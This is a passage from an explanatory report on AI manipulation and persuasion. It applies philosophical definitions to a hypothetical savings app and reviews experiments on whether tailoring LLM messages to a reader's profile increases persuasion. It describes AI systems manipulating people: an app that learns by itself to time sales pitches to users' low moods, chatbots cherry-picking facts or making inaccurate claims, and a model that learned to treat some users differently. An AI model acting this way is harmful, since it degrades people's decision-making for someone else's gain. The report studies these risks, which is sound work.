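Sunstein has since added a condition in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), where he calls manipulation a form of trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice. By this definition, the host is not being manipulative. But Sunstein's example was a joking guilt trip about how sad he would be if people disliked his book, so "trickery" doesn't seem to require hiding anything.

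### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions less suited to the situation. Barnhill, whom Sunstein quotes, builds on Noggle's work and defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for such states, in ways that typically or probably aren't in that person's interest.

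This account fits Janice's case well. Mike makes her feel guiltier than a holiday in New York warrants, which is manipulation even though she can see him doing it. The account also allows honest appeals to emotion. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, but the fear the pictures arouse is in proportion to the danger.

Sunstein objects to the part about self-interest, because a salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car that the buyer ends up enjoying. Dropping that part answers his objection. Defaults are a harder problem, because they work largely through inertia. A saver who leaves a box ticked may have no false belief, excessive desire or misplaced emotion, and may just not have got round to unticking it.

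### Indifference to reasons

Klenk looks at why the influencer chose a particular method. On this account, people act manipulatively if they want someone to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons for it. Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but changed the word to "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because many manipulators plan with great care.

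The best argument for this account is a case by the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks sound arguments are the most effective way to win. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating the voters, because she chooses her methods without regard to whether they show voters good reasons. The account also avoids making manipulation depend on whether the victim notices.

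One test for manipulation is whether the influencer would have acted the same way even if doing so gave people no reason to do what was encouraged. For example, the meditation app Headspace sends its users reminders to be mindful. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent them to keep people using the app, even if the reminders gave users no reason to meditate.

One objection is that this makes much ordinary selling manipulative. Klenk accepts that, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, since parents often manipulate small children. His position is consistent, but it makes the word "manipulation" less useful. If most adverts are manipulative, a regulator or a customer needs another test to pick out the ones that matter.

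### What the definitions imply for the saver

None of these philosophers discussed the saver's app, so the table applies their definitions to it.

| Version of the app | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Faulty states of mind (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate message | No | No | No | Yes, if the app chose it only because it sells |
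| Rushed default | Probably | Probably | Only if the saver mistakes the tick for advice | Yes |
| Low-mood reminder | Yes | Probably | Only if it distorts what the saver believes, wants or feels | Yes |
| Commission ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The commission ranking counts as manipulation on every definition, though for different reasons. The saver can't see what determines the order, lacks a fact they need to think about it, and may falsely believe the top fund is the best. And the provider didn't choose the order to show anyone a reason for buying.

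The climate message is true, relevant and easy to check, so it could count as manipulative only on Klenk's account. If the saver's app chooses its messages by expected revenue, it resembles Gorin's politician. Two apps could therefore send the same saver the same true message, and only one would be manipulative.

Noggle's account is the most lenient about the rushed default and the low-mood reminder, because the app detected and exploited the saver's hurry and sadness but didn't cause them. On the other accounts, exploiting them is enough to make the app manipulative. The reminder is close to an example that Susser and colleagues give, and would condemn as manipulative, in which a psychiatrist's adverts appear to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst.

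If the provider means well and preselects the cheap index fund for savers in a hurry, this isn't manipulation under Barnhill's condition about self-interest. Susser and colleagues could still call it manipulative, because in their view manipulation harms the process of deciding even when the decision turns out well. They add that a large enough benefit can justify that harm.

Part of the disagreement is about what an accusation of manipulation implies. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always damages autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply that people can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that whether a technology reduces autonomy is an empirical question. A "yes" in the right-hand column is therefore a less serious accusation than a "yes" under hidden influence.

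### Can software manipulate anyone?

Susser and colleagues and Sunstein both hold that manipulation must be intentional. Sunstein notes that cold weather and snow affect people's choices without prompting them to deliberate, but says it is more useful to reserve the word "manipulation" for intentional efforts. If the provider's staff decided to target savers in a low mood, this requirement is met. But suppose the app found the tactic by trial and error, learning that a certain pattern of late messages predicts sales, and nobody at the firm knows that the pattern tends to mean the saver is sad.

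Philosophers dispute whether language models have intentions of the relevant kind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Montemayor, who argued that GPT-3 had no communicative intentions because it had no communicative goals, with Attah, who thinks that such models may have them in a weak sense. Computer scientists haven't settled the matter either. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a standard textbook's authors called the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell".

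One way round this is to define intention by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a test by Ward and colleagues, under which a system intends an outcome if it would no longer prefer its course of action were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Suppose the saver were certain to buy the managed fund whatever the app did. If the app would then have no reason to prefer sending a reminder when the saver was in a low mood, it timed the reminder to get the sale, and so it intended the sale. The test can be applied without assuming that the app has a mind. But it is less clear that the app intended to exploit sadness, because it may not distinguish sadness from anything else that comes with late messages.

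Klenk solves this by replacing intention with function. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, which explains its design whether or not anyone intended it. Likewise, a recommender system that maximises viewing time has the function of keeping people watching, so its influence on them is not accidental. On this view, the app can manipulate the saver even if no human or machine meant to.

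### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four dimensions that a definition of manipulation could use and finds problems with all of them. It doesn't offer a definition of its own.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues draw this as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The incentive exists if the arrows lead from the system's action, through the person's behaviour or state of mind, to the reward. The saver's app has one, because the reminder affects the saver, the saver buys the fund and the provider earns €4. But an incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also happen without an incentive, because a model could in principle produce manipulative text by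 chance.

Intent is meant to separate such accidents from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. An app might show intent if it keeps sending reminders when the saver's mood is low, but not if it tries this once while experimenting. They suggest that researchers could change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to preserve its influence. For example, if the provider blocked late reminders and the app began sending them at other times when the saver seemed low, that would be evidence of intent. There is no agreement on how much evidence is enough.

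Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. An influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. This division seems too simple. Janice knew what her father was doing and didn't welcome it, but she doesn't seem to have been coerced, because she could still have gone to New York. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say yes.

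Judging harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The managed fund could look harmful if the saver would otherwise have bought the index fund, but beneficial if the money would have stayed in a current account. When the aim is to change opinions, the choice of comparison is also politically contentious. But a definition of manipulation that leaves out harm could also cover software that chooses maths exercises, since its purpose is to change what students believe.

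Carroll and colleagues conclude that, without an agreed definition of manipulation or reliable measurements of it, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people unintentionally. They also conclude that precautions are probably justified.

### From outcomes to mechanisms

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, treat persuasion as a broad category that contains both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rationally persuasive output gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making. Developers can apply both definitions to a model's output without having to establish what the model intended.

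El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm done by the outcome from harm done by the process. Honest persuasion can lead to a harmful outcome, as when someone follows good advice about a nutritious meal and cooks it for a child with an allergy that neither the cook nor the adviser knew about. Manipulation harms the person's decision-making even if nothing else goes wrong. When they wrote, companies' policies mostly dealt with outcomes, for example by forbidding content that encourages self-harm. They wanted to add checks on the process, partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. For example, advice to count calories may help one user but harm another who is already underweight.

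Likewise, if the saver's managed fund does badly over ten years, the cause might be bad luck. But anyone who can inspect the app can check today whether it invents a deadline or hides a fee.

El-Sayed and colleagues rank six groups of mechanisms by their risk of harming the process of persuasion. Deception and openly manipulative strategies such as fearmongering rank highest, followed by human-like behaviour, building rapport and altering the choice environment, with personalisation lowest. They say the ranking isn't an exact science and invite others to contest it.

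The distinction is hard to apply. Mental shortcuts are often sensible, as when a saver always picks the cheapest fund. A message saying "this is the cheapest fund" appeals to that shortcut without degrading the decision, so someone has to judge where degradation begins, just as someone has to judge what counts as "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition. Real conversations also mix the two kinds of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise but also shames clients about their bodies. Finally, checking outputs would not catch Gorin's politician, whose arguments are all sound. That may be acceptable, since a bad motive behind a good argument is hard to detect and does less damage than a false claim.

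### Who is responsible?

The people who design and deploy the app remain responsible for what it does because they set it up, as Mills and Sætra argue about the restaurant's personalised menus. The provider also collects the money and, unlike the saver, can inspect the records. Carroll and colleagues stress that attributing intent to a system doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility for making it safe, however unpredictable it becomes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* assesses intent by looking at the design, and treats an outcome as intentional if the algorithm has a certain structure because that structure causes the outcome. By that test, an app built to sell the managed fund sells it intentionally.

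But nobody built it to exploit low moods, and the provider may say that nobody could have foreseen it. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, connect this to what Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap", where a learning system's behaviour goes beyond what the usual rules of liability cover. The training experiment by Williams and colleagues shows how this could happen, since their model learned to treat 2% of simulated users differently without being told to. The gap widens if one company trains the model, another builds the marketing software and a third runs the app, because each can say that it supplied only one part.

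The philosopher Marcia Baron's account of manipulation between people, which Carroll and colleagues cite, offers a partial answer. She argues that manipulators needn't be aware that they intend to manipulate, as long as they want a result and are reckless about how they get it. A provider that rewards software for sales and lets it try almost anything fits this description. The provider only had to know that such software may find people's weak spots, a risk researchers have published warnings about for years, without predicting that sad savers would buy more in the evening.

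This still leaves part of the gap open, because a provider might restrict what the app can vary, test it for such tactics and keep reviewing the results, and still be taken by surprise. Calling that provider reckless would be unfair. But it would have to stop the practice when it found out, and it may owe the savers compensation, because people can have a duty to put something right without being to blame for it.

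Narwane and colleagues also consider how users help to deceive themselves by readily treating a chatbot as a person. They say that recognising this might give users back some control, and they suggest research into sharing responsibility among those involved. Klenk's worry about blaming victims applies here, because the saver doesn't know what the profile contains or what reward the app is maximising, and so could reasonably have guarded against very little.

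### Is a flood of selected facts rational persuasion?

Suppose the saver asks the chatbot about the managed fund and gets 40 facts in ten minutes. They cover the fund's best year, its managers' qualifications, its prizes and the companies it owns. All of them are true, but the chatbot never mentions that the index fund costs less and did better over the same period.

Each fact looks like rational persuasion because the saver can inspect and reject it, but together the facts are misleading. Carroll and colleagues give a simpler example, in which someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane tells them about real recent crashes. Sunstein imagines officials warning that people who don't follow some advice will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He counts this as mild manipulation, though possibly justified if it saves lives. El-Sayed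 and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways of altering a choice environment, because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more.

All persuasion is selective. A barrister presents one side of a case, and an estate agent doesn't dwell on a house's damp. This is usually tolerable because the audience knows which side the speaker is on and can hear from the other. But a saver who mistakes a chatbot for a neutral adviser doesn't know there is another side to hear.

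The number of facts is also a problem. If checking one fact takes three minutes, checking 40 takes two hours, and few savers will do that in the middle of a chat. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that an argument in language too technical for its audience isn't really rational persuasion, and the same could be said of an argument too long for its audience to assess. This matters particularly for language models, because they appear to be persuasive partly because they pack in factual claims.

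A reasonable test is whether the saver would feel misled on seeing what the chatbot left out. By that standard, a short list that includes the fee is better than a long one that omits it. The test doesn't establish how much a seller has to volunteer, and probably can't, because that depends on the role the saver thinks the chatbot is playing.

### Is personalisation wrong in itself?

El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation, and think that fitting an argument to the listener can be part of persuading someone properly. Someone in a hurry has reason to hear that the train is faster, and someone worried about emissions has reason to hear that it is cleaner. The danger, they think, is that personalisation makes other mechanisms more effective. For instance, fearmongering may work better on someone the system has identified as anxious.

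Susser and colleagues are more suspicious. Companies defend collecting personal data by saying that customers want relevant services, but the same data shows when and how each person is easiest to influence. Susser and colleagues doubt that the benefits of personalisation outweigh this risk, and recommend collecting less data.

Judging by the saver's app, both are partly right. The commission ranking is the clearest case of manipulation in the table, and it involves no personalisation. The climate message is probably better for being personalised, since the fact it gives is more useful to a saver who cares about oil companies. Personalisation makes the rushed default worse. Preselecting the most profitable fund for everyone would already exploit inertia, and doing it to people in a hurry exploits it more efficiently.

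The low-mood reminder is different because personalisation makes it wrong, rather than making a separate wrong more effective. The app chose that evening because the saver was vulnerable. If the provider sent the same reminder to every customer at eight on a Tuesday evening, some of them would happen to be feeling low, but hardly anyone would object. The objection to the personalised version holds even if tailoring has no effect, because the app still searched for a moment of weakness.

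## Does tailoring a message to its reader make it more persuasive?

Tailoring a message to its reader sometimes makes it more persuasive, but usually not by much. The largest test so far is reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Chatbots with no information about the people they talked to moved those people's political opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, and chatbots with such information moved them by about 0.43 points more. In smaller experiments, tailoring has sometimes produced larger gains, sometimes produced none, and in one case made the message less persuasive.

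To measure the gain from tailoring, researchers have to have the same model write to everyone but give it only some people's profiles, and keep everything else the same. Many well-known studies instead compare a chatbot that tailors its messages with a human, or with no message at all. These studies can show that the chatbot is persuasive, but not that tailoring is the reason.

### From Facebook adverts to GPT-4

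Matz and colleagues ran the best-known early test, a field experiment on Facebook published in 2017. They predicted users' personalities, focusing on extraversion and openness to experience, and showed them matching adverts. It involved more than 3.5 million people, according to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, summarise the result as an increase in clicks and purchases. Around the same time, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica boasted that it had swayed voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities.

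The Facebook experiment has a design weakness, because two versions of an advert can reach different kinds of people. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects which members of that audience see each advert, based partly on predictions of who will respond. If the matched adverts reached keener shoppers, they would have sold more without being more persuasive. The size of the experiment doesn't solve this, because a larger sample reduces chance errors but not a systematic difference between audiences.

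Language models made it easy to write a different advert for each person in a controlled experiment. Matz and colleagues did this in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). In the paper's last study, ChatGPT wrote adverts for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike trainers. The 297 participants had filled in a personality questionnaire months earlier, and the researchers compared adverts based on each person's answers with adverts from a generic prompt. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports that personalised messages did better across several of the studies, especially for openness and extraversion.

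Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found something similar for political adverts in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), although Eder and colleagues describe the individual effects as small. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, describes the earlier finding as one about which adverts people *judged* to be more persuasive, and people can judge an advert persuasive without changing their minds.

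Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested tailoring by putting participants' details into GPT-4's prompt and having the model write each person a political message in real time. The messages were persuasive, but the difference between tailored and untailored ones was not statistically significant.

Teeny and Matz replied that this didn't settle the matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarises their argument that tailoring a message to someone's age or gender shouldn't help if that trait doesn't matter much to the person. A model may need richer information, such as personality or moral values. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) largely agreed. They had tested only one model, with one way of prompting it and only demographic data, and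 they expected later experiments to find some advantage from tailoring.

### Debates with and without a profile

Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, its odds of increasing its opponent's agreement were 81.7% higher than a human's, according to Eder and colleagues. An increase of this size would turn a one-in-three chance into slightly less than one in two. Without the information, GPT-4 still did better than humans, but Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) note in *Tailored Truths* that this difference was not statistically significant.

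The 81.7% figure compares GPT-4 with a human, and GPT-4 may have had part of that advantage without the profile. The figure therefore does not show that the profile made GPT-4 about 80% more persuasive, although Timm and colleagues summarise the study that way. The profile's effect is the difference between GPT-4 with the profile and GPT-4 without it, which has its own margin of error. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the two groups differ. Yazan and colleagues also report that the advantage appeared for weak and moderately strong opinions but not for strong ones.

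The experiment by Timm and colleagues also doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. They had a small OpenAI model debate 33 people, and its best strategy changed their opinions 51% of the time, compared with 32% for a static argument by a human. But that strategy combined tailoring with made-up statistics, a live debate and three copies of the model that conferred before each reply. Any of these could account for the difference.

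Studies of personalisation can be misleading if they leave out an untailored group. Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots knew participants' political preferences. An analysis afterwards identified personalisation as the most effective tactic. Lin and colleagues then ran a fourth experiment in which some participants received untailored answers, and found no significant difference. Costello and colleagues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% with chatbots that responded to each person's own beliefs, but all their persuasive conversations were personalised, so the result provides little evidence about whether personalisation was necessary.

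*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. The standardised difference was 0.02, where researchers usually call 0.2 small. The results varied a lot between studies, and no single factor, such as the model or the topic, significantly explained the variation. Only one of the 12 estimates, from Salvi's debates, involved a personalised model. The meta-analysis therefore shows that language models can match people at persuasion, but it doesn't establish whether tailoring helps, because it compared models with humans rather than tailored messages with untailored ones.

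### Larger experiments on political opinions

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailored and generic messages in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political and social views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position. Some participants read a generic message, some read one tailored to their demographic and political characteristics, and others had a short conversation with the model. The messages moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control groups, and the tailored ones did about as well as the generic ones.

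The experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so a large gain from tailoring is unlikely, but they could easily have missed a half-point gain.

Argyle and colleagues also reduced each of GPT-4's messages to a one-sentence summary and found that the tailored and generic messages made largely the same arguments, though they presented them differently. The researchers regard this as a strength, because the comparison isolates tailoring from the quality of the argument. However, it also means that they tested a rather mild kind of tailoring, since a real campaign could choose a different argument for each voter.

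Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK with a combined sample of 76,977, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants, whom the researchers recruited online between December 2024 and May 2025 according to Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint, rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a chatbot. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers tried three ways of personalising them:

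- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, in the model's prompt.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions, explanations and nine other facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model on the same kind of information to choose, from several draft replies, the one most likely to persuade that person.

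None of these added more than one point in any experiment. The combined estimate was 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is very probably real but small. The result also answers part of Teeny and Matz's objection, because the models had information on what people thought about the issue and why, although they didn't have a personality test or a list of moral values.

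Other changes made more difference:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts (open models) | 2.32 |
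| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by as much as 51%, the best prompt by 27%, and personalisation by about 5%. A political campaign with a limited budget would do better to improve its prompt than to buy voters' data, though personalisation's half-point gain could still matter in a close election if it reached enough people and lasted.

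Even a chatbot with no profile of someone can tailor its replies by answering the objections that person raises. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to whatever the chatbot learns from the conversation. In the same experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Some of this advantage may come from responding to the individual, and some from the longer exposure or the larger number of arguments. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, but their conversations were shorter.

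### What made the chatbots persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which tailors an argument to the listener by presenting it in terms of their own values, did worse than the plain instruction.

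The researchers then counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. Giving a saver 40 facts about the managed fund in ten minutes would be an example of the study's most effective strategy.

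The evidence that facts themselves persuade people is good but not conclusive. The correlation between strategies was high, at 0.77, but with only eight strategies its confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers varied the instructions and training but did not vary the number of claims on its own. A model that offers more facts may also sound more expert or write longer replies, and either could explain part of the effect.

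Many of the chatbot's claims were inaccurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of the chatbot's claims inaccurate.

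The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. The researchers told one version of Llama, Meta's open model, to make up information. It made more inaccurate claims than the version with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but wasn't significantly more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that models become careless when they try to produce a lot of evidence. If so, a persuader could stop making false claims without losing much influence, provided the model could find enough true facts to replace them.

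### Tailoring the argument or only its packaging

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that the effect of tailoring depends on what it changes. Rahman and colleagues asked 240 American investors, in four groups of 60, to rank three real but anonymised pharmaceutical stocks. Each person then talked to a chatbot that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and ranked the stocks again. In one group the chatbot adapted its style to the person's personality. In another it used the person's demographics and values to decide how to frame its arguments and what to emphasise. The third group got both kinds of tailoring and the fourth got neither. The recommendation and the underlying evidence didn't depend on the group.

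Adapting the style had no reliable effect. With tailored arguments, the share of people who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Tailoring the arguments also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's ranking (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38 times). This is one of the clearest gains from tailoring in these experiments, and the task closely resembles the saver's choice between three funds.

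But the same people also rated how likely they were to invest in each stock, and tailoring made almost no difference to those ratings. The gap between the chatbot's first and last choices moved in the chatbot's favour by 27.6 points with tailored arguments and 27.4 points without them. If tailoring had greatly changed what people wanted, the ratings should have moved more with it. Tailoring may mainly have tipped decisions that were already close, since the researchers had picked stocks with no obvious winner.

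Yazan and colleagues found that tailoring could backfire. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and experts who recommended setting money aside for its risks. A chatbot running on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments for everyone. For some participants, it explained the arguments with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies. For some, it added praise and emojis.

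The plain version was the most persuasive. Adding either the analogies or the warm tone alone reduced the chatbot's effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither the analogies nor the tone had a detectable effect on decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the chatbot.

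The analogies may have diluted the argument. They made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. For example, telling a gardener that flood defences are like drainage in a flower bed doesn't show why the experts' estimate is too high. Dilution is an untested explanation, and the loss of persuasiveness is itself uncertain, because the sample could reliably detect only effects about a third larger than the ones the researchers found.

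By contrast, an investor's attitude to risk affects which stock suits them, so an argument based on it may give them a better reason to agree. Yazan and colleagues cite two other studies that fit this pattern. In one, explanations based on people's own criteria for a decision raised agreement with an AI's advice in two of three tasks. In the other, people relied less on models that imitated the way their social group speaks. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, which found that tailoring to people's behaviour and attitudes as well as their demographics had an advantage in changing their habits.

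This would also help to explain the weak results in politics, since someone's age and gender are often poor guides to which argument about immigration they will find convincing. It remains a hypothesis because no experiment has directly compared relevant and irrelevant personal information across several kinds of decision.

### Wrong profiles and hidden signals

In real use, a system may have the wrong profile of its reader. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested this with short social media appeals for six cancer charities. People wrote half of the appeals each participant saw, and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to roughly the opposite profile. Participants could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

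In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised charity appeals raised no more than generic ones, and falsely personalised appeals, which used a wrong profile, raised less. In the second, with 642 people, personalised appeals raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for falsely personalised ones. In both experiments, readers rated GPT-4.5's falsely personalised posts as less persuasive than its generic ones.

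The gain in the second experiment was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent per appeal. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so better tailoring by the AI can't explain it. The researchers had replaced the academically trained human writers of the first experiment with ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves. That may have made the human appeals fit their readers better, or the two results may differ by chance. Because the six appeals competed for the same 10 cents, the experiment shows which appeals people favoured, but not that personalisation would make them give more in total.

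A system can also adapt to signals that people don't know they are sending. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual reality headsets and argue with a chatbot that took the opposite side. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about the data, they rated the chatbot that received it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over the whole study, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

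These are large effects for a persuasion experiment, but the signals may not have caused them. When the researchers gave the chatbot the data, they also instructed it in the prompt to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt. When they removed the data, they also removed these instructions. An earlier check showed that the data and the instructions together visibly changed the chatbot's replies, while either alone rarely did. But nobody tested whether the instructions alone would have made it more persuasive.

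The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without the data. If people find a more assertive chatbot more persuasive, the same style might have worked on everyone without any sensors.

### Why the results conflict

Findings differ partly because researchers measure different things. They may ask people how persuasive a message seems, record whether their opinions change, or observe what they do. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people talk to a chatbot that either shared their opinion on a topic or opposed it. People rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, although this left much less room to change their minds. Matching its personality to theirs had little or no effect. Even direct measures can give different results, as when investors changed their rankings but not their ratings.

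The profiles also differ. Teeny and Matz argue that personality, values and a person's own account of an opinion may be more useful than demographics. But richer data hasn't always produced a larger gain. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models much more than demographics and still found a gain of less than one point. A model may have useful information but fail to use it well. Timm and colleagues cite research in which models were poor at predicting which texts people would find persuasive.

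Tappin and colleagues avoided that problem by first testing messages on people, then using machine learning to work out which message suited which group. They also set a demanding comparison, measuring tailoring against the single message that worked best overall. According to Timm and colleagues, the targeted messages were 70% more effective. A 70% gain on a small effect is still small, even though it sounds much larger than 5%. If the best single message moves opinions by one point, targeting would add 0.7 points. Argyle and colleagues count this study among those with muted and conditional results.

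Comparing a tailored message with a weak generic one makes tailoring look more persuasive than it is. If a researcher asks a model for "an advert for trainers" and then for one aimed at a sociable 30-year-old, the second may persuade more people only because the more detailed request produced livelier writing. To rule this out, the researcher has to put as much effort into the generic advert as into the tailored one.

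Small samples give noisy estimates. If changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment would need about 19,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. With 100 people in each group, it could reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more. If an experiment that size reported a statistically significant gain, its estimate would have to be at least 4 points, almost ten times the true gain of 0.43. Small experiments can therefore miss modest gains and exaggerate the ones they find, and journals and newspapers are more likely to notice the exaggerated ones.

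Even accurate profiles are of little use if the same message works best on nearly everyone. Argyle and colleagues compared people with different starting opinions and found that some groups were easier to persuade than others, but that within a group, generally no type of message was clearly more persuasive than the rest. A campaign that knows who is easy to persuade can still save money by contacting only those people, and it can send them all the same message.

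Hackenburg and colleagues also take their small gain as evidence that people don't differ much in which political messages move them. This similarity is probably the main reason tailoring has had so little effect in the large political experiments. It may not hold for shopping or investing, where people's circumstances and tastes give them different reasons to choose. The results could also change as models improve, since most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Yazan and colleagues used a newer model and found no advantage, but they restricted the model to prepared arguments.

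### What a decisive test would need

A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of four groups:

- People who receive no persuasive message.
- People who receive the best generic message, which the researchers have selected by testing many versions on other people.
- People who receive a message tailored to their own profile.
- People who receive a message tailored to a stranger's profile.

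The gain from tailoring would be the difference in persuasiveness between the tailored message and the best generic one. Including a group whose messages were tailored to a stranger's profile would help show whether the fit matters or whether people simply like messages that sound personal. A similar control would have helped in the headset experiment, where the researchers could have given the chatbot the same instructions but another participant's heart rate.

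Researchers would need to give the model the same instructions about facts and evidence in every group, and check that the messages were similar in length and accuracy. Otherwise they might mistake the effect of a few extra claims for the effect of tailoring. They should also test more than one kind of profile, including some inferred by a model. In most of these experiments, the model used participants' answers to a questionnaire, whereas a company often has to guess this information. The experiments may therefore overstate what a company could gain from the same type of information, although a company with years of purchase records may have information that no questionnaire covers.

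Researchers should measure a real decision with something at stake, and check weeks later whether it lasted. They would need tens of thousands of participants to detect a gain as small as the one in UK politics, but a few thousand would be enough to tell whether tailoring ever produces the large gains that its sellers and critics expect.

Nearly all of the existing experiments also tailor only the wording. None of those described here personalises the default, the order of options and the timing of the decision, and then adjusts all three over several months. A suitable test for the saver's app would show some savers a screen based on their own profile, some the single screen that works best overall, and some a screen built for another customer. It would then record which fund they bought, what they paid in fees and whether they still wanted the fund a year later.

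## Can a conversational assistant steer what people choose and buy?

Chatbots can steer what people choose as well as what they think. In one shopping experiment, 61.2% of people picked an e-book that a chatbot had been instructed to promote, compared with about 20% expected by chance. But the stakes were low, and the experiment did not test whether knowing more about each shopper made the chatbot more effective.

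### Choosing an e-book

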